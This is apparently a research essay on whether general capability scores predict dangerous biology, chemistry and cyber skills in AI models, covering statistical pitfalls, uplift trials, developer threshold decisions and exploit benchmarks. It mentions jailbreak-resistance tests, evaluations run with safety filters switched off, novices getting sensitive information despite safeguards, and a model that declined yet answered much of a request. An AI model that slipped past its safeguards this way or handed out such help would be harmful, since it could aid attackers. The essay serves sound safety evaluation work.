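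Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the full-group correlation from a narrow group. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains that the standard formulas assume a straight-line relation and the same scatter around the line at every level. AI models may break both, for instance if a dangerous skill appears suddenly at high capability, or if some developers specialise in it. The estimate also depends on which larger group researchers use. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises this issue for employment, where the reference group should be all applicants for a job, not only those hired. For AI, including every model since 2019 would produce a higher "corrected" correlation than including only models from the past year.

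Range restriction and the time trend also overlap, because models of similar strength tend to come from the same period. A researcher who corrected fully for both would count part of the same effect twice.

### Noise in the tests

A model's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions the test contains and how a grader reads an ambiguous answer. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences between models. Noise brings the measured correlation closer to zero, according to a formula that *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

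measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of G × reliability of D)

Suppose the true correlation in the invented data is 0.95, and the reliabilities are 0.95 for G and 0.94 for D. The formula gives the measured correlation of 0.90. If the evaluators switch to a less consistent test of D, with a reliability of 0.70, the measured correlation falls to 0.95 × √(0.95 × 0.70), or 0.77. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that dangerous capability is fairly separate from general capability, even though only the test of D changed. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* reports a simulation of 200 people taking two tests, in which the measured correlation was 0.41 when the true one was 0.7.

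The same test is less reliable when the models are close in ability, because the noise stays the same size while the real differences shrink. In the full set, the general score has a noise variance of 0.05. Among the ten frontier models, the score's total variance is only 0.11, so its reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The drop to 0.57 that I calculated for these models already includes this effect.

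The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the general index and the dangerous-capability test share questions, a lucky guess on one can raise both scores, and the measured correlation may be too high.

### Ceilings, refusals and unequal effort

Saturation makes strong models look more alike than they are. Suppose a model with actual ability D scores σ(2 × (D + 1)) on a benchmark of 200 questions, where σ is the logistic function. Raising D from −1 to 0 raises the score from 50% to 88%, but raising D from 1 to 2 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Luck in the choice of questions can hide a difference that small. The correlation among the strongest models therefore moves towards zero, but the correlation across all 40 models may stay high because the benchmark still separates weak models from strong ones.

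A very difficult test creates the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where every model scores zero until one suddenly succeeds. When the general score saturates, two models may have the same G even though one is much stronger, and the stronger model's D then looks unexpectedly high.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a case in which a ceiling lowered a correlation. The study compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with a test of resistance to jailbreaks. With a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request and got the maximum safety score, and the correlation between the tests, controlling for academic knowledge, was 0.50. Averaging over three jailbreaks removed the ceiling and raised the correlation to 0.72. Item response theory can sometimes help without a new test, although no method can separate two models that answer every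 question correctly. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the ability estimates still separated models whose raw safety scores were above 95%.

Refusals can bias a correlation in either direction, depending on which models refuse more. Suppose that, in the invented data, refusals lower measured D by an amount that varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.5. If this amount is unrelated to general capability, it acts as noise, and the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If stronger models refuse more, so that refusals lower measured D by an extra half unit for each unit of G, the correlation falls to 0.68. This second case could easily happen, because developers have the most reason to add safeguards to their strongest models. If weaker models refuse more, at the same rate, the correlation rises to 0.95.

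Unequal elicitation has similar effects. Evaluators exaggerate the correlation when they give the strongest models better tools and more attempts on dangerous-capability tests. If their effort varies for reasons unrelated to the models' general capabilities, it adds noise, which weakens the correlation.

For a single model, too little elicitation on the dangerous-capability test produces a negative residual, which is falsely reassuring. Too little elicitation on the general tests makes the residual too high, so the model looks unusually dangerous for its general level. If poor elicitation lowers both scores by 0.5, the predicted D falls by 0.45 and the residual changes by only 0.05. The model then looks less capable than it is but ordinary for its general level, so readers can't detect the error from the comparison.

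### Few models, and related ones

If the 40 invented models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.95. With ten models, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.98. The correlation of 0.57 among the ten frontier models has an interval of about −0.10 to 0.88, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly as strong as in the full set.

Even when two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across n models varies around zero with a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 1). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which used 15 models, gives a standard error of about 0.27 and describes this as small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. In *FUSE*, which used 12 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, and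 preferably more. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

Small samples have already misled researchers in this field. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity, which measures how accurately models recognise safe behaviour, fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for twenty. The correlation between specificity and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 for seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but 0.02 for eighteen. Among random sets of seven drawn from those eighteen, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

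Five models from one developer also provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. For a rough idea of the loss, we can use a rule that survey statisticians apply to averages. They divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of members in each group and ρ is how similar those members are. With five models per developer and a ρ of 0.5, the 40 invented models carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval around 0.90 would widen to about 0.69 to 0.97.

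Researchers can avoid choosing a value for ρ by repeatedly drawing whole developers at random with replacement and recalculating the correlation each time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for its correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. With eight developers, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relation was probably positive, but its strength was very uncertain.

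### How a high correlation can miss a dangerous model

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a D of at least 1, its capability threshold. A new model has a G of 0.5, so its predicted D is 0.45. The model will still reach the threshold if its residual is at least 0.55, which is about 1.3 times the residual standard deviation of 0.44. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 10%.

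The chance depends on the correlation because a lower correlation means more widely scattered residuals:

| Correlation between G and D | Residual standard deviation | Chance that a model with G = 0.5 crosses | Chance that at least one of five such models crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 18% | 63% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 10% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 5% | 21% |

The last column assumes that the models' residuals are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, each model has about a 90% chance of staying below the threshold, so all five stay below it 58% of the time. If the models came from one developer and had similar residuals, the chance that at least one crossed would be lower, between 10% and 42%, but if one did cross, several probably would.

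Suppose that the developer tests only models with a G above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, about 6% of the models that cross the danger threshold would go untested. At 0.7, about 23% would. A drop in the correlation that might sound modest makes the rule miss about four times as many dangerous models.

For decisions about a threshold, the residual standard deviation is more useful to the developer than the correlation, even one computed only among frontier models. The correlation is 0.90 in the full set and 0.57 in the frontier group, but the residual standard deviation is 0.44 in both, so the chance of crossing the threshold is 10% whichever correlation a researcher reports.

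A developer also needs the slope in the test's original units. Two tests might both have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, even if scores range from 20% to 80% on one and from 20% to 26% on the other. A reader asked about this distinction in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an essay that accompanied the paper by Ren and colleagues. One of the researchers replied that they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks.

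The calculation may underestimate the danger if large residuals are more common than a normal distribution predicts, for instance because some developers train models specifically for hacking. The cyber scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are an example of a large positive residual.

Some of the residual may still be predictable from other tests. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other eleven. An average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and a profile of three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods, but the average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. A developer might likewise predict a dangerous skill better from a model's strengths and weaknesses than from its general score alone.

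### Which correlation answers which question

A correlation across all 40 models can tell a developer whether more capable models are generally more dangerous. It can't tell the developer what happens from one of its own releases to the next. Suppose that one of the eight developers released these five models:

| Release | G | D | Change in G | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
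| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

Within this series, the correlation between G and D is 0.96. The correlation between the changes is −0.97. The developer's models clearly became more dangerous as they became more capable, but the largest rise in danger came with the smallest rise in general capability. The same invented data set has now produced four quite different correlations:

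| Comparison | Correlation | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | Are more capable models generally more dangerous? |
| Frontier models | 0.57 | Which of today's leading models are likely to be more dangerous? |
| One developer's series | 0.96 | Have this developer's models become more dangerous as they improved? |
| Successive changes in that series | −0.97 | Does a large rise in general capability come with a large rise in danger? |

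Researchers have often calculated the first of these because it needs only one set of published scores. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says that the method makes most sense for models trained in similar ways, or even from a single family, and that correlations found in one set of models may not persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. For example, a developer that removed hazardous knowledge from its strongest models would change the correlation without changing the test.

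Few developers have released enough models to estimate correlations within their own series well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found six developers with at least four models each. Within each developer's models, the correlations between academic knowledge and two measures of safe behaviour varied in sign, and they averaged close to zero across developers. Those measures concerned conduct, not dangerous skill, but the variation between developers is a reason not to assume that an industry-wide correlation applies to each company.

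Correlations between changes are the hardest to measure, because each change contains the noise from two scores. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the noise variance is 0.10 for a change in G and 0.12 for a change in D. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09), the reliabilities of the measured changes are only 0.47 and 0.43. Even if the true changes in general and dangerous capability were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be about 0.45. A developer who found a weak correlation between changes in the two capabilities from one model to the next would need to test each model repeatedly to learn whether they were really advancing at different times.

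## Chemistry and biology: from test scores to help for a real user

A language model can't grow a culture or run a chemical reaction, so it can usually contribute to a chemical or biological attack only by helping a person who does the physical work. For that help to succeed, the model has to know the relevant science and apply it to the user's particular problem, and the user has to ask useful questions, notice bad advice and carry out good advice. General capability scores predict a model's knowledge well and the quality of its practical advice fairly well. It is much less clear whether they predict what a user can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

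### Knowledge

AISI measures scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions require written answers about experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools, as well as general knowledge. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022 models scored roughly 23% in biology, about 40% below the specialists in relative terms. The best models overtook the specialists in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored roughly 61%, about 60% above the specialists in relative terms. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

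AISI publishes the best result at each date without naming the models, so outsiders can't check whether models that were more capable overall scored higher on biology than others of the same age.

Results for named models come from *FUSE*, whose knowledge test has 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Its researchers gave every question to twelve commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, released between March 2023 and August 2026. They scored the models with a form of item response theory that allows for guessing:

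chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's knowledge, b is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. A model that knows nothing relevant has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and a model whose knowledge matches the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Twelve models are too few to estimate a separate slope for each question, so the researchers gave every question the same slope.

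Overall accuracy rose with each release in all three families with more than one model in the study. It rose from 55.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 84.0% for GPT-5.5, from 67.5% to 78.5% for the Claude models, and from 76.9% to 79.6% for the DeepSeek models. Accuracy in individual subjects rose less consistently. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, biology accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.4%, while chemistry accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 knew less biology. The researchers used the models' ordinary commercial interfaces and counted empty replies as wrong answers, so a filter that blocked some biology questions would also have lowered the score.

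Most of the questions are ordinary science. Only 304 concern a specifically hazardous topic, and the researchers classed 138 as specific enough to enable a harmful task. Every model did worse on those 138 than on the full set:

| Model | Released | Full set | Enabling questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.0% | 71.7% | 12.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 82.2% | 67.4% | 14.8 |
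| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.0% | 73.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 79.6% | 78.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 78.6% | 71.0% | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 78.5% | 65.9% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 78.1% | 65.2% | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 77.0% | 68.1% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 76.9% | 65.9% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 68.1% | 63.8% | 4.3 |
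| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 67.5% | 50.7% | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 5.6 |

A gap between a model's scores on the full set and on the enabling questions weakens the correlation only if it varies from model to model, and here it ranges from 1.3 to 16.8 points. If every model lost exactly ten points on the enabling questions, the full set would still predict those scores perfectly. The FUSE researchers report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the full set and the 304 hazard-specific questions. For the 138 enabling questions, the correlation calculated from the table is about 0.83. Among the nine models with the highest full-set scores, it is only about 0.6.

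Range restriction explains part of that last drop, and noise probably explains more. Predicting each model's enabling score by subtracting the average gap of about ten points from its full-set score would give a typical error of a little over four points. With only 138 questions, luck in the choice of questions could produce much of that error. The comparison also provides little evidence about biology, because chemistry supplies 265 of the 304 hazard-specific questions. And the full set isn't an independent general score, because it contains the smaller sets and draws on GPQA, which general indices often include.

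Even so, the results fit the high correlations that Ren and colleagues found between WMDP scores and general capability in older models. Models that do better on general science questions also do better on questions about hazardous science, although the ranking of the leading models can change when the questions become more specific.

### Practical troubleshooting

Troubleshooting questions are a step closer to real help. A model first beat human experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. The experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. On questions with images, such as a photograph of a petri dish, models' answers were much worse than a PhD student's advice until mid-2025, when models passed the experts on these too.

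Beating experts on short questions therefore no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. Models found longer tasks harder. When AISI asked them to design plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use as tools, they could find the pieces in online databases but struggled to complete a design.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, is the closest thing to a shared industry test of practical troubleshooting. TakeoverBench's page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks model scores, uses the VCT because the large developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and exclude overtly hazardous material. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3, released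 in April 2025, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

Scores are low partly because a model has to select all the correct answers to a question. If each question had five statements to judge, and the judgements were independent, the virologists' score of 22.1% would mean that they judged 74% of statements correctly, since 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. o3's score of 43.8% would mean that it judged 85% correctly. It would then have made about 40% fewer mistakes than the virologists, which is a large advantage but sounds less dramatic than doubling their score.

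In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, beating every other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat all the experts.

Scores from different reports aren't always comparable. SecureBio describes a test with 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Developers who use only the text questions have about a hundred. The human baselines also vary slightly. Most experts answered only a subset of the questions, so "better than every expert" can depend on a few answers from each person.

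### Does the order match general capability?

Newer models generally do better on the VCT, as they do on general benchmarks. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models over three years on eight biology tests, some taken from general benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA. The best score on the text-only VCT more than quadrupled. TakeoverBench lists these later results:

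| Model | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 38% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 37% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% |

These scores have a rank correlation of about 0.79 with the models' release dates, so any index that rose steadily through 2025 would have correlated fairly well with the VCT. Models with similar general scores can still score differently on the VCT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were one to three points apart on the ECI in Epoch AI's table, depending on the setting, but nine points apart on the VCT. Different reasoning settings may explain some of the VCT gap.

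A test of hazardous knowledge can also be a poor guide to troubleshooting. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared the company's Code World Model, which specialises in programming, with three other open-weight models on several biology tests. BioLP-Bench, one of the tests in the table, measures whether models can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.

| Model | WMDP biology | VCT (text only) | BioLP-Bench |
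|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were level on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b did much better on both troubleshooting tests. The text-only VCT is small, so the difference there is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 25 points assuming the two scores are independent. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, which Llama 4 Maverick doesn't have.

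The WMDP questions may have become too easy to show the difference between these models. A general index with hard reasoning tests might separate them better, even though WMDP is about biology and most of the index is not. General reasoning could be more relevant to practical advice than a few more points on a test of hazardous knowledge.

A general index could also be wrong in the other direction. Meta says Code World Model competes with larger models on software engineering tests, but it scored lowest of the four on WMDP biology and the VCT, where it only roughly matched human experts. An index made largely of coding tests would probably overestimate its biology capabilities.

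### Refusals and the ranking of the strongest models

SecureBio has written three successors to the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens of special concern, and World Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of experts have. SecureBio's results for the pre-release GPT-5.5 were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
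|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

The last column makes some older models look stronger than GPT-5.5. SecureBio left refused questions out of the score so that refusals wouldn't count as wrong answers, but this can inflate the score. Suppose a test has 50 routine questions and 50 sensitive ones, and a model would get 80% of the routine questions and 40% of the sensitive ones right, or 60% overall. If it refuses all the sensitive questions, it scores 40% when refusals count as wrong and 80% when they are left out. The corrected score is accurate only if the questions a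 model refuses are about as hard for it as the ones it answers.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered. If its refusals counted as wrong answers, it would have scored about 53%, and most of its lead over GPT-5.5 would disappear. The correlation between these results and a general capability index could therefore differ considerably depending on how evaluators treat refusals.

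Testing a low-refusal version of the model avoids this choice. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both such a version and the model that OpenAI planned to launch.

Refusals are not always easy to identify. On one set of protein design tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined and then offered an alternative that answered much of the original question. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, so some responses counted as refusals must have earned marks. For those tasks, a high refusal rate would have understated how much help a user received.

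SecureBio also tests models as agents that use software tools to do biological work on a computer. In one of these tests, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, GPT-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any. It reasoned well about the biology but sometimes failed because of simple programming errors, such as wrong indentation. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models exceed human experts most clearly on well-documented tasks that mainly involve code, and are closer to expert level when a task needs biological creativity. Better general coding ability would therefore raise some biology scores even if the model's knowledge of biology didn't improve.

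### Novices at a computer

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, and uplift studies measure what people can do with it.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use language models and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

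The models working alone often did better than novices using them. When a task requires only an answer, a novice could in principle give the model the whole problem and copy its answer. The novices evidently got less from the models than they could have, because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A benchmark score may therefore overestimate how much a model helps an untrained person, even when the task involves no physical work.

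AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols, mentioned earlier, found an effect of similar size, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The odds of success were 4.7 times as high in the model group as in the internet group, but the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would imply 54% in the model group, or 2.7 times the rate.

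Earlier studies found much smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, language models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. The larger effects in recent work are what we would expect if general capability and digital uplift were linked. But the recent studies also used different tasks, participants and safeguards, so they can't show how much of the increase came from better models.

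### Novices in a laboratory

The results are very different when participants have to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model parts of a virology procedure in a physical laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the other had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

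With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial of this size has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate. For an 80% chance of detection, the models would have had to more than triple the success rate, to about 22%. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect on these participants but weak evidence against a moderate one.

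In a post-hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues also estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

Modest gains on each task could compound over a whole procedure. Suppose a novice must complete three tasks in a row, with a 40% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each task by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise to 0.56³, or 17.6%, which is 2.7 times as high. A trial with 153 people would detect even that difference only slightly more than half the time. The calculation assumes that success at each task is independent of success at the others and that the model helps equally with all of them, and either assumption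 could be wrong.

### Why the two kinds of study differ

One way to understand the difference is to divide success into two parts:

chance of success = chance of getting correct advice × chance of carrying it out

In a hypothetical computer-based problem, a novice finds the right answer 20% of the time with the internet and 80% of the time with a model. Carrying out the advice is trivial, so the model makes success four times as likely. In a hypothetical laboratory task, the internet already provides good instructions 60% of the time, and a model raises this to 84%. If the novice can carry out good instructions only one time in five, success rises from 12% to about 17%. The model therefore makes success 1.4 times as likely, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues estimated.

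In this example, a perfect adviser could raise the laboratory success rate to at most 20%. Improvements in a model's general capabilities soon stop raising that rate unless they also improve the user's hands-on work. Because the rate is so low, researchers also need many participants to detect an effect.

The participants' ratings support both parts of this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching tacit knowledge, practical skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a culture sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The internet group had access to the same videos, so it wasn't as far behind as it might have been on a set of difficult written problems.

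How participants used the models may also have affected the results. They received four hours of training before the study, but Hong and colleagues think that using the models effectively may take more skill in asking questions than this gave them. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation could mean that the model helped, but more determined people might both ask more questions and succeed more often.

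The models in the trial are also more than a year old. The best VCT scores have risen from about 44% in mid-2025 to at least 52%, and models have become better at interpreting photographs, which could help a user judge what has gone wrong. The trial's result may no longer hold, but a gain of eight points on a written test does not show that the physical obstacles are gone.

Some researchers think these obstacles were smaller than the trial suggests. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and current frontier models can guide a user accurately through a complete virology procedure. However, the trial measured whether novices could follow guidance successfully, which accurate guidance doesn't guarantee.

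Automation might change the relation between test scores and practical help more than better advice would. Chan and colleagues report three experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. When a robot does the handling, the result depends less on the user's manual skill and more on the model's coding ability, which general benchmarks measure well. Scores would then predict practical help better, at least for people with access to such equipment.

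How much a model helps also depends on the user's prior training. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. State programmes may gain relatively little, but even a small improvement could be important when they already have specialists and good equipment. A general capability score can't reflect these differences between users.

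None of these studies reports a correlation between general capability and uplift in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues compared people with and without language models. To test whether uplift rises with general capability, researchers would have to give different groups models of different strength, and with success rates this low they would need far more than 153 people.

### Developers' threshold findings

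Developers need evidence about biological risk before they release a model, usually long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial. Much of that evidence comes from the question-and-answer tests described above, sometimes along with expert judgement.

In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio about a week to test pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio ran benchmarks, and three biologists with PhDs spent about 22 hours questioning the models. The biologists found strong reasoning and experimental plans like those of ambitious postdoctoral researchers, but the model occasionally misread a published paper and defended its reading until someone pointed out the error. SecureBio thought the models would probably be less helpful to novices because they tended to withhold practical details, but that experienced people could still use them to plan. It concluded that this potential to help experts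 remained a critical concern. SecureBio based this conclusion on the models' knowledge and reasoning and on conversations with them, and didn't measure whether the model helped anyone do more laboratory work.

Under its safety framework, Meta aims to prevent two biological and chemical outcomes: the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. In May 2026, based on its assessment of Code World Model, Meta placed the model within its "moderate" risk threshold and released it with open weights.

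This finding depends entirely on automated tests of knowledge and experimental design, including the VCT, WMDP and Meta's own private questions. Meta ran no trial with human participants. It also didn't retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, which someone who downloaded it could do.

Knowledge tests can provide better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't identify a mistake in a protocol will be little help to someone who has made one, but identifying it may not be enough to help a novice with poor technique. But Code World Model did about as well as human experts on the text-only VCT, scoring 23.8% compared with their 22.0%, and was similarly close to them on SecureBio's molecular biology and human pathogen tests. Meta instead argued that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk because it performed at or below the level of similar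 models that people could already download.

This comparison with other open-weight models is reasonable for a single release, but it could let danger increase gradually over many releases. Meta's 95% intervals for the text-only VCT extend about six to eight points on either side of each score, so a three-point improvement over earlier models would fall within that margin. Once released, the improved model would become part of the baseline for the next one, which could be three points better again. Ten such releases would add 30 points, though none would clearly exceed what was already available.

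## Cyber attack skills

Unlike a biological attack, a cyber attack needs no laboratory work, so a model can run programs, read the results and try again by itself. Attacking software also draws on the programming skills that AI developers work hard to improve. As we might expect, scores on many kinds of cyber test seem to follow general capability closely. The clearest exception is exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack.

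### Attack skill as a by-product

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber skills. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on the hardest of AISI's hacking puzzles. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cyber skills Anthropic had tried to limit in training, scored 48.6%. AISI took the result as a sign that attack skill is increasingly a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy.

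If AISI is right, we would expect competing developers to reach similar levels at similar times. But we would expect the same if both companies had trained their models for security work, which has plenty of paying customers. A model whose developer wasn't aiming for cyber skill provides a better test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reports that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 still did far better than the earlier Opus 4.8, and sometimes came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

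| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
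| CyScenarioBench: success on nine simulated operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. In OSS-Fuzz, models must find flaws in open-source programs without hints and then exploit them. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so refusals should have had little effect on the scores.

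Opus 5 also improved greatly on ordinary coding and long office tasks, so the most natural explanation for its cyber gains is that they were a by-product of general improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer can teach a model a good deal about security without intending to. Anthropic's training data included material generated by other models, and ordinary programming data contains many examples of people finding and fixing flaws.

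AISI has also compared how fast cyber and software skills improve. On its short cyber tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering. At those rates, the cyber horizon would become 5.9 times as long in a year, and the software horizon 7.2 times as long.

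The two rates are hard to tell apart. AISI's cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when one model at a time was left out, and an earlier estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months. AISI timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Even an exact match wouldn't prove a common cause, since most AI skills have improved quickly over the same period.

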